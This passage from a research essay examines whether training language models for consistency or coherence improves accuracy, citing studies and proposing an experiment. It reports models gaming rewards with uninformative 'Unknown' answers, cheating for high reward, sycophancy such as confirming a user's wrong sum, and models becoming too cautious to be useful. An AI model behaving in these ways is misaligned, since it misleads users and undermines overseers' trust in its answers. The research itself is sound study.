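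Dragonevskiy's facts-only runs had a similar problem. The model's accuracy on new facts rose from 55 to 83 per cent, but its answers to claims and their negations were no more consistent with each other than before. In the earlier four-run experiment, they became noticeably less consistent.

Rewards based on outcomes can also encourage uninformative answers. When Chandak and colleagues used only a Brier-style reward, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40 per cent of samples. Under that reward, a guess with a 0.05 chance of being right earns 0.05² = 0.0025 on average, even if the model states its confidence correctly, and "Unknown" earns 0. Adding a point for each correct answer raises the guess's average to 0.0525. With this change, the model said "Unknown" about 4 per cent of the time.

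### Making a model agree with itself

Other recent methods train a model to give similar answers across samples or wordings, without calculating bets. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven of these methods on models they had deliberately given one of four faults.

| Fault | Runs in which it became less common |
|---|---|
| Broad misbehaviour learned from narrow harmful examples | 72% |
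| Cheating to get a high reward | 63% |
| Relying on misleading patterns in the data | 50% |
| Sycophancy, such as confirming a user's wrong sum | 25% |

Africa and Mani suggest that training for agreement tends to remove cheating because cheating takes many forms, but increases sycophancy because sycophantic answers nearly all follow the same template of validation and praise. But retraining a model on one of its own answers to each question also reduced the first two faults, so agreement may not be the cause. This simpler method did not increase sycophancy. Training for agreement barely increased it in Llama models that developers had already trained on human feedback.

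Checking for consistency doesn't show a developer which of two conflicting things to change. *Self-CTRL* (2026) rewards a model when the rules it states predict its behaviour. If a model's stated rule is to refuse certain requests but it complies with them, training can reward it either for refusing or for stating a looser rule. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned models so that their predictions would settle sooner, but we have seen that settled answers can be less accurate than first ones.

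A crude reward for consistency can also make a model worse. When *CLARity* (2025) measured consistency by matching fixed patterns of text, accuracy on the validation questions fell by 11.4 per cent, and the model wrote shorter responses to fit the patterns. Itamar Pres and colleagues, who argue for consistency training in *Position* (2026), expect some models to avoid contradiction by becoming too cautious to be useful. They recommend combining consistency training with rewards for helpful and specific answers, or limiting how far the model can drift from its earlier behaviour.

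### Which leads to which?

There is a mathematical reason to expect accuracy to bring coherence, but not the reverse. The probabilities that the evidence supports for a set of events are themselves coherent, so no one can make a large arbitrage profit by betting against a model whose answers are all close to them.

Some of Dragonevskiy's measurements fit this explanation. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model's answers conflicted more on subjects it probably knew less about. The median profit on negations and rewordings was 0.000 for questions about capitals, but 0.43 for the heights of mountains and 0.48 for the lengths of rivers.

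But the negation results show that learning the truth about some claims doesn't automatically correct a model's answers to related ones. Coherence training might help. If a model learns that a claim is true, a betting penalty could lead it to correct its answers about the claim's negation, rewordings and consequences, even where the developer has no correct answers. This would make the model more accurate, and we should expect the gain to be largest when few questions have known outcomes.

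To find out, we could train copies of one model on the same forecasting questions with known outcomes, then score them on events that happen after training ends. One group would learn only from the outcomes. A second group would also get a betting penalty for incoherent forecasts on related questions whose outcomes it isn't given. A third group would use the same extra computing time to practice further with the original outcomes. We would also adjust the first group's forecasts to the nearest coherent ones without further training.

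If the copies with the betting penalty had the best Brier scores, we could conclude that coherence training had improved their beliefs. If they did no better than the adjusted forecasts, the training would have achieved no more than a simple correction could. To test whether training for accuracy improves coherence, we would check whether the copies trained only on outcomes became more coherent, including on negations, and whether those that gained the most accuracy also gained the most coherence.

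The experiment would need about 35 copies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-percentage-point improvement in accuracy, if accuracy varied between runs as much as it did for Dragonevskiy. We should also repeat the experiment with, say, 500, 5,000 and 50,000 known outcomes, because a penalty that helps when outcomes are scarce may add nothing when they are plentiful.
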